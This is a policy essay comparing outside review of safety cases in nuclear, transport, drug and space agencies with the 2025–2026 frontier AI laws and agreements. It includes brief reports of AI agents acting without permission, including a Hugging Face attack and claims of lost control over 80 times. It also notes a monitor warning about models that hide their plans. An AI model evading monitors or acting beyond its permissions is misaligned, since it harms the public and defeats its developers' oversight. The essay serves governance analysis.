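A safety case also provides an argument from the hazards to a conclusion about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which a list of hazards does not. Murphy, Gilbert and Lewis, in *How Reliable Is My Safety Case?*, describe safety cases as an aid to nuclear operators and regulators who have to decide whether a plant is suitable to run. Without a written safety case, the argument would exist only in the heads of the people making the decision, where nobody else could criticize it.

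The Nimrod case poses problems for both Leveson's and Kelly's arguments. BAE Systems looked for hazards, as Leveson would want, and listed the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. The search did not help, because people who already believed the Nimrod was safe treated the results as paperwork. A different method would not necessarily have changed their minds. But Kelly's reply depends on critics who do their job, and the two organizations that were supposed to check BAE Systems' work did not do so properly. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest where the review is a formality, because nothing then stops an author's bias from affecting the decision.

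The nuclear regulator has tried to learn from this. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod case and the traps its authors fell into.

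## Public bodies whose advice may be refused but must be answered

Britain's offshore regulator can keep an oil platform shut until it accepts the operator's safety case. Several American review bodies can only advise, and the agency they advise may refuse the advice but is expected to answer it. Outside reviewers of AI developers can usually only advise too, and in most cases no one is obliged to answer them.

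### A board for nuclear weapons plants

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to review the safety of the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants. The Board's *Enabling Legislation* (2016) describes the Secretary of Energy as both operator and regulator of these plants. The Secretary therefore judges the safety of the department's own work, much as an AI developer judges the safety of its own.

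The Board cannot order a change. Instead, the section of the U.S. Code headed *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out an exchange with deadlines:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments.
2. The Board publishes the final version and invites the public to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publishes the response. The Board can allow up to 45 days more.
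4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board must reaffirm or revise its advice. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and report it to Congress.
5. The department has 90 days to write a plan for whatever the Secretary has accepted, and a year to complete it. If the work takes longer, the Secretary must tell Congress why and when it will be finished.

The fourth step is the most useful to copy because it lets the Board rebut a bad reason for refusing and makes the Secretary decide again with the rebuttal on record. The Secretary may still refuse, so Pettit would object that the department is judging its own case. The decision passes to the President only when the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health.

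The law also covers refusals unrelated to safety. If the Secretary decides that a recommendation is impracticable for budget reasons, or would interfere with the supply of nuclear weapons, the Secretary must report this to the President and Congress. The department can refuse because of cost, but it is supposed to say so openly instead of inventing a technical objection.

Even this procedure doesn't guarantee a clear answer. *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (ExchangeMonitor, September 2019) reported that the Board had given the department until late September to decide on its recommendations about what it saw as safety defects at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. If the law had required only a "response", a letter that neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations might have been enough.

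The Board has also had to defend its access to the plants. The law originally gave it "ready access" to facilities, staff and information. In 2018, the department issued an order that exempted lower-hazard facilities from the Board's oversight, and the Board protested that the law allowed no such exemption. Congress sided with the Board in December 2019, changing the wording to "prompt and unfettered access" regardless of a facility's hazard category, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. In return, the Board may not publish information that the law protects, including records of the department's internal deliberations.

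METR and Apollo have no body like Congress to appeal to. If an AI developer restricts their access, they can complain publicly or leave, but they depend on the developer being willing to invite them back.

### Graded replies in transport safety

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. U.S. law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each recommendation the NTSB sends to the department. The answer must state whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything it plans to adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendations and replies in a free online database.

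The NTSB also classifies each reply as acceptable or unacceptable and decides when to close a recommendation, so a department can't close one just by announcing that it has dealt with it.

The NTSB has for years reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone, but in this figure a new warning label counts as much as a refit of a whole fleet. The figure also covers companies and other recipients who, unlike the Secretary of Transportation, have no duty to reply. If investigators avoid proposing changes they expect a recipient to refuse, that also raises the adoption rate.

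An agency can also accept a recommendation and then fail to carry it out. Congress's audit office recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) include target dates in its first replies when it agreed to act (GAO, 1996). Without a date, the FAA could delay an agreed change indefinitely without missing a deadline. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary of Transportation must now report to Congress each year on the reasons for each missed deadline and each new refusal.

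The NTSB and the FAA have long disagreed about a system called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In lets pilots see the broadcasts of aircraft nearby. In 2010, the FAA ordered most aircraft in busy airspace to install ADS-B Out by 2020 but left ADS-B In optional, although the NTSB had been calling for both. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

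Nobody can be sure that the equipment would have prevented the collision, and the FAA may have had reasonable doubts about the cost in 2010. But after the crash, Congress could see from the NTSB's past recommendations what the FAA had declined to do. The NTSB compared two bills and noted that the ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In everywhere the NTSB had recommended it, while the ALERT Act would not. The NTSB's long record of advice helped turn a technical dispute into a question for legislators, but only after a fatal crash.

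The FAA sometimes offers a substitute instead of refusing outright. According to FLYING, an aviation magazine, the NTSB wanted the FAA to require crash-resistant recorders on certain turbine-powered aircraft. The FAA was not considering such a rule and chose to poll operators about voluntary data monitoring. The poll could easily look like progress in a list of actions taken, which is a good reason for the reviewer, not the recipient, to grade the reply.

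### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a new drug. The votes do not bind the agency. Federal law gives the responsible official 90 days to tell those affected what the FDA has decided, or why it has not decided yet, and requires the agency to document its reasons for any decision.

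*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. It was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest. Departures were more common when the committee was divided, but they were not associated with media coverage or statements by members of the public.

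In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found a similar level of agreement, with the FDA following 88% of votes on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. But the direction of the disagreements depended on when they checked. These are their figures for votes on new drugs, except for the last row, which follows from the other two.

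| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a vote in favour | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Approved after a vote against | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Departures in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

If counting stops after one year, as it did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the FDA looks cautious. With longer follow-up it looks lenient, because many of the early "refusals" were only delays. Some of the later approvals may have followed new evidence that the committee never saw, in which case the FDA was waiting for evidence rather than overruling the committee.

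The FDA more clearly overruled its advisers on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. They voted that it should wait for trial results before approving the drugs, and it approved both before the results were available. For pembrolizumab, another cancer treatment, the FDA waited for the results as its advisers had recommended, but did not consult them about the new data.

The high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the committees changed the FDA's decisions. Votes and decisions on new drugs matched 86% of the time after one year, but they would have matched about 55% of the time even if they had been unrelated, because both usually favoured approval. The committee and the agency also look at the same trials, so they could reach the same conclusion separately. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA may organize a committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

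The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, committees had reviewed 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. The decline may have innocent explanations, such as the cost of preparing for meetings, but a duty to answer advisers still does little when the agency doesn't consult them. The NTSB and the nuclear board are better placed because they can make recommendations without being asked.

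The FDA also doesn't sell the drugs it approves. An AI developer has a commercial reason to be more lenient than its reviewers, so the FDA's record of following advice probably overstates how often developers would follow their reviewers' advice.

### NASA's panel before the loss of Columbia

Congress set up NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts. The law required the panel to advise the head of NASA on hazards but set no deadline for NASA to answer. The panel published its reports, received written replies and testified before Congress, but it still found NASA's agreement easier to get than the money for repairs.

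The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2001* (2002) praised the safety of current flights but warned that "the Panel's safety concerns have never been greater." NASA was using money meant for long-term safety to keep the ageing space shuttles flying. NASA had agreed a year earlier that it needed to plan further ahead, but the panel reported that the situation had since worsened. Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chair, repeated the warning to a House subcommittee in April 2002. His written *Statement of Richard Blomberg* (2002) called it the strongest safety concern the panel had expressed in his 15 years with it.

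NASA replied in May 2002, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2002* (2003) reprints the replies. NASA began its answers to each of the first ten recommendations with "Concur". One of these recommendations was to maintain its planned funding for new cockpit electronics, and NASA concurred even though it was cutting that funding. It explained that budget pressure had led it to fund only the first stage and defer the second. The panel marked the recommendation "closed", perhaps because the first stage included important safety improvements.

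"Closed" meant only that the panel considered the answer adequate. The panel had also asked NASA to restore the shuttle's deteriorating ground facilities as quickly as possible. NASA agreed and said it spent money on the most urgent areas as funding became available. The panel closed that recommendation too, in a correction slip, although the same report warned that the repair backlog was growing and made a new recommendation to reduce it.

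NASA made some progress in 2002, when it extended its planning for the shuttle as the panel had wanted, and the panel's next report was much more complimentary. But the panel's membership had also changed. In 2001, NASA adopted a new charter that required members to rotate, and it asked five of the nine to step down. All nine had left by the end of 2002, though several of their replacements had already worked for the panel as consultants. There is no proof that NASA wanted to get rid of its critics, and the departing chair's last report was not timid. But because NASA could replace its reviewers, it is difficult to tell whether the change in tone reflected NASA's progress or the panel's new membership.

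On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The panel had finished its report for 2002 before the accident, and the Los Angeles Times (2003) noted that it did not mention foam, so NASA could have followed all of the panel's advice and still lost *Columbia*.

The panel came closer to the organizational causes when the same report warned that NASA's safety oversight groups no longer had independent lines of reporting and funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists earlier reviewers who had made similar criticisms. The commission on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office within months, so anyone counting recommendations in 1986 could have recorded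 it as a success, but its head did not have that authority, and safety work elsewhere still depended for money on the programmes it was checking. Government auditors complained about this in 1990, and another review found in 1999 that the safety organization was not independent enough.

During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, and managers refused. The engineers then had to show, without the evidence they needed, that the shuttle was in danger. A safety case is supposed to put the burden of proof on those who say the system is safe.

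The accident board thought better advice would not be enough, so it recommended an independent technical authority. This body would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide when to waive them, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. Managers would no longer be able to overrule safety engineers on those questions. The need was obvious from the waivers already in force. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards it had listed as able to destroy the shuttle and its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

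One of the board's models was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks that Air Force rockets are ready for launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups could differ in many other ways.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted NASA to produce a detailed plan for the new authority before flying the shuttle again, and to report to Congress on its progress every year. NASA wanted to resume flights, so the deadline for the plan gave it a practical reason to act.

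### Agreement and completed change

The response rate depends on what the recipient does, so it can be much lower than the share of recommendations the recipient accepts. Suppose a developer accepts 85% of its reviewers' valid findings but completes only 70% of the repairs it promises. Its response rate is about 60%. If 10% of safety cases are flawed and reviewers find half the flaws, as in the earlier figures, the share of flawed cases falls to about 7%. An outsider who counted acceptances as repairs would expect it to fall to 5.75%.

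Someone has to check the repair itself to know whether a promise was kept. The NTSB's database and the Energy Department's one-year limit at least make overdue promises easier to notice. NASA's panel also tracked its recommendations, but it could close one on receiving an adequate answer, so its record was a poor guide to whether NASA had fixed the problem.

An outside audience matters most when it can act on a refusal. Congress restored the nuclear board's access by changing the law. Blomberg's warning, by contrast, came when space policy was a low priority in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This Time, Space Shuttle Concerns Will Be Heard*. Publishing a refusal helps even when nobody reacts immediately, because people can return to the reasons after an accident or when new evidence appears.

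These cases cannot show how much difference a duty to answer makes, because nobody has compared similar agencies with and without one. The four bodies also differ in expertise, budget and the kind of advice they give.

AI developers would need a faster timetable than the Energy Department's. Even without extensions, an accepted recommendation to the department can take about 17 months from the first draft to the deadline for completing the work. METR sent Anthropic its first list of disagreements after 19 days, so a short exchange about the most serious objections seems possible before a release. A deadline tied to the release would also work more like the accident board's condition for resuming shuttle flights, because the developer would have to answer while it was still waiting to release the model.

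## What laws and agreements on frontier AI require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditors will check whether a developer obeys the law and its own safety policy. The law does not require them to judge the developer's safety argument, nor does it require the developer to respond to them. By contrast, the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject the nuclear safety board's advice.

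California will regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, the European Union relies mainly on its own regulator, and the White House has collected voluntary promises. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Outside review required | Must the developer answer the reviewer? | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | No | Attorney general, if the developer broke the law |
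| California SB 53 | In force | None | No | Attorney general, if the developer broke the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, rules due by 2028 and registration from 2029 | None | No | The state, but only against the auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | None | No | Attorney general, if the developer broke the law |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Outside tests of models, with exceptions, for developers that sign the code | No, but it must justify its decision to the regulator | European Commission |
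| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Outside check of internal controls | No, but it promises to fix problems | The company's own board |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, places its main duties on developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and make very large models. It concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

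From 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces such risks. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with this part of the Act. The audit is narrow in scope. For example, the framework must cover how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release, but the auditor only needs to check that the developer carried out the review as described.

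The wording could allow a broader audit. The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor may have to examine whether a reassuring claim is true. A later section, on federal rules that could replace the Illinois ones, describes equivalent audits as covering a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". An auditor could cite both passages as grounds for examining the safety argument, but could also reasonably stop at the checklist.

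Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, and auditors' hope of repeat business was a large part of the problem with factory audits in Gujarat. Illinois doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice, but the Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

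The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act gives the auditor no express right to interview staff or to run its own tests on a model.

The Act also protects employees who report a serious danger to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to the auditor. The state's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves intact, might protect them. But after the dismissals at OpenAI, few employees would want to talk to an auditor without knowing whether it does.

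Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It is unclear whether officials can demand the full report. One clause gives them access "with redactions", while another exempts unredacted reports they hold from freedom of information requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected them to have some.

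Under the Illinois Act, only the attorney general can sue for the main violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer under these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer violates the Act by failing to hire an auditor, but not by receiving a bad report, and the Act gives no one the power to stop a model when an auditor finds a flaw in its safety case. From 2027, Illinois bars large developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

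### How the Act would treat a weak survey

Suppose that in 2028 an invented developer releases a model after asking 16 employees whether it could soon automate AI research. As in the Anthropic survey that METR criticized, the lowest possible answer covers every probability below 50%. The developer nevertheless announces that its staff consider the risk very low. An auditor notices the problem a few months later, and events proceed as follows:

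1. The auditor compares the survey with the developer's framework. If the framework promised only to consult staff, the developer complied, and the Act does not require the audit report to mention the weakness. If the framework promised evidence that could distinguish a 1% risk from a 45% one, the survey is probably a material deviation. The auditor must then describe it, explain the reasons for it and include any recommendations for better compliance.
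2. The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It might remove details of the survey as a trade secret, if it can justify doing so.
3. The attorney general receives the redacted copy and can seek a penalty if the developer broke its framework or made a materially misleading claim. The developer has a defence if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable in the circumstances.
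4. A year later, an auditor, not necessarily the same one, examines the developer's compliance again.

Whether a developer can be fined for a poor assessment depends heavily on how it worded its own framework. It can be fined for using a poor survey if it promised rigorous evidence, but probably not if it promised "staff input". Developers therefore have a reason to promise less. The Act limits this only slightly, because it specifies which subjects a framework must cover but not how good the assessments must be.

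The rule against misleading statements could be more useful than the audit rules. Once an auditor has explained why the survey cannot support the claim, the developer would find it hard to argue that repeating the claim was reasonable. The developer would then have a legal reason to correct its public statements, though not necessarily to change its decision about the model. This reason depends on the attorney general being able to see the relevant passage and being willing to bring a case about the design of a survey.

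The Act does not require the developer to reply to the auditor, repeat the survey, restrict the model or tell the state what it has decided to do. The auditor has no express right to take the finding to the attorney general, and the developer may require the auditor to keep it confidential. Audits are also scheduled by calendar date rather than by model release, so the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads about the survey. In the earlier formula, the Act could raise the detection rate but does little directly to raise the response rate.

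### California, New York and Connecticut

Illinois borrowed most of its Act from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a template. Illinois's audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law," according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

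California's SB 53 requires a developer to say how much it used outside evaluators, but the developer may answer that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, has the same rule. Neither law gives outsiders the right to see the developer's evidence or to demand a reply. The laws help outside review mainly by giving critics more published material to work from.

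*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach of California's SB 53, which trusts companies to manage risks while giving public bodies some means of checking their claims. The report argues that acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need. So far, California has done more to trust companies than to check their claims, and the report concedes that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

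California's governor signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that deal with the reviewers. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An IVO must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, which is closer to reviewing a safety argument than the Illinois audit is. It must also be free of the developer's control, though the developer may pay it at market rates.

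SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Lawmakers also removed most of the reasons for hiring one voluntarily. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces earlier versions, one of which would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. Under the enacted law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case, not conclusive. A later draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, included a new commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of legal compliance, but the commission and the assessments were dropped.

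From 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, prohibits anyone from selling or conducting audits of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. The auditor gives its report to the company, which has no duty under this law to publish or answer it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law sets good requirements for the report's contents. The auditor must suggest a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate and disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. A similar disclosure rule would have helped readers of METR's early reviews by requiring METR to say what it was unable to check.

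The rules on auditor independence became weaker during drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while working on the audit, so an auditor could be hired the week after signing a favourable report. The state can remove a registered auditor for misconduct, but it can't use the law to make the audited company fix anything.

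Illinois will require audits by people the state has not vetted. California will vet auditors, but frontier developers don't have to hire them.

A Connecticut law of spring 2026 creates a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the Institute for Law and AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. To encourage developers to hire an IVO, the law would let certification help a company defend itself in court, without fully shielding it from liability. The developer would typically choose and pay the IVO. An IVO that refuses certification would deprive the company of that legal advantage, which gives its findings somewhat more force than an ordinary opinion, as long as the company can't get the same certificate from another approved IVO.

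### The European Union

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws, because under all of them developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. This fairly describes what the companies must do, but the European Commission has far more power to intervene than the American states.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any "systemic risks". In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did, and show compliance another way.

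A developer that follows the code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must justify the developer's view that the remaining risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is very close to a safety case whose author must name some of the defeaters. The AI Office reads the argument and can act on a flaw. The Illinois Act does not ensure that an outsider with that power sees the argument.

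The code also requires independent private evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice, and it must give the AI Office any available reports as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators do not have to review the developer's whole safety argument. The public may learn little, because the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

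If the AI Office is not satisfied, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks legally binding, whereas promises to NASA's old safety panel were not. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which gives critics outside the company a recognized channel.

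The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million, which is enough to affect a decision about a model.

Unlike an oil company in the North Sea, an AI developer doesn't need the regulator to accept its safety case before it starts. In the survey example, the AI Office could ask for better evidence and eventually restrict the model, but people might already be using it. The outcome would depend largely on whether the office had enough skilled staff to notice the flaw, since a regulator that files the reports without reading them would repeat the failure over Nimrod.

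### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves".

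The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside party will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

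Like a compliance audit, the external review can confirm that a control operates as intended without showing that it is adequate. For example, a working monitor could miss a model that never puts its plans into words, as METR warned about Claude Opus 4.

The promise to fix problems is stronger than anything in the Illinois audit rules, which require only publication. But the company's own board members decide whether it has kept that promise. The commitments set no deadlines and do not mention publishing the outside reviewer's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing, so six companies could each hire a different reviewer to do a different job.

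The accord allows for the possibility that lawmakers will turn its commitments into rules. Even without such rules, it could have some legal effect. A company that publicly promises outside assessments and doesn't carry them out might face a claim that it deceived the public. California's case against OpenAI includes a claim of public deception.

### Whether developers should hire licensed verifiers

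Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are central to a wider dispute about who should check frontier AI. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance non-profit Fathom, wants the government to license private organizations to do it. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement in 2023. The government would decide which outcomes are acceptable, and licensed verifiers would work out how to test whether a developer achieves them.

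A state could decide that no model may give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A licensed verifier would then choose the laboratory questions, the methods for trying to trick the model and the standard of evidence. If a new technique made the old tests useless, the verifier could replace them within weeks, while a legislature might take years to amend a law. A verifier that failed to achieve the outcomes the state had set could lose its licence.

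Supporters argue that legislators and officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that competition would push verifiers to improve their tests. Freedman also hopes to separate technical findings from political decisions about how much risk to accept. The strongest point in favour of their plan is that, unlike the Illinois Act, it would require a verifier to assess whether the model is safe enough, so a developer could not pass just by following a weak policy.

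Under Fathom's proposal, companies would choose whether to take part and would receive some protection from lawsuits if they did. Hadfield's proposal would require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that this regulator could also impose meaningful penalties, which Fathom's verifiers could not.

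Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks developers would choose lenient verifiers. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If one agency would not give a bundle the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalty for an inflated rating came years later and never threatened the agency's survival. The agencies were also certified by the government, so a licence alone would not solve the problem.

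Scholl expects AI customers to provide less discipline than customers in other industries. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because they could lose the building. Some buyers of AI might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because that developer could spend more effort on useful features and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

Both sides cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* treats the firm's ruin as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which gives auditors a strong reason to be careful. Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few remain, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency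 exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. The threat of losing its reputation also didn't make Arthur Andersen stop Enron in time.

AI verifiers might have even less to fear from a wrong approval than rating agencies do from a wrong rating. Loans fail often enough for people to compare ratings with results. But if a verifier wrongly approves a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe will occur in the first ten years. In that case, the verifier would look competent, and the state would have no failure to cite when deciding whether to revoke its licence.

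The comparison with credit rating agencies is also weaker because AI developers gain less from a favourable review. A top rating let banks sell loans that many investors could not otherwise have bought, so banks gained a great deal from a lenient agency. Under California's SB 813, an audit is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit, so developers have much less reason to shop around for a favourable one. They also have less reason to commission an audit at all. If legislators make certification more valuable, there will be more reviews, but leniency will also become more profitable.

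Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their verifiers, as it did for the factories in Gujarat. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. He overstates this, because verifiers could compete for licences, or for a larger share of the assignments, by finding more planted errors in old safety cases. Rewarding good judgement about new dangers would still be difficult, because nobody has the right answer to check it against, but that problem would remain if developers chose their verifiers.

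The Institute for Law and AI accepts Scholl's diagnosis and proposes compulsory liability insurance as the solution. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the resulting damage, whereas a verifier risks only its reputation and its licence. The insurer would therefore have a reason to examine the developer's safety argument closely, charge more if it is weak and refuse coverage if it is very weak. A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

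Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage in a year, and its insurer has $5 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million because it can't lose more than it has, so it would have reason to account for only about a twentieth of the danger. Insurers also have no past claims from AI catastrophes on which to base their prices. Compulsory insurance could work well for costly but limited accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, while leaving catastrophic risks largely to regulators.

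The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations that report to federal overseers as well as to their clients. This reporting duty would improve on Illinois's approach, but LawAI objects that developers would typically still select and pay the verifiers. Virginia has asked a state commission to study independent verification and recommend legislation.

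These objections don't show that private reviewers are worse than public ones. The main problem with the rating agencies was that the companies they rated could replace them. A state could let private experts do the technical work but choose the experts itself.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its agents acted without permission. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

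California is suing OpenAI under general laws, not one written for AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

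In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge could order changes that no outside reviewer can demand. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. But the state also says its subpoenas produced mostly public material and redacted messages, and that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about those cases. An auditor who relies on a contract is unlikely to get more from an unwilling company than an attorney general with subpoenas.

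A lawsuit also comes after the harm is done. Bonta opened his formal investigation in September, about two months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. The incident did limited damage, so the state still has time to prevent a worse one, but an investigation and lawsuit would be of little use after a catastrophe. The threat of a suit may still make developers more careful beforehand, and could give them a reason to take reviewers' warnings seriously, since ignoring a written warning would look bad in court.

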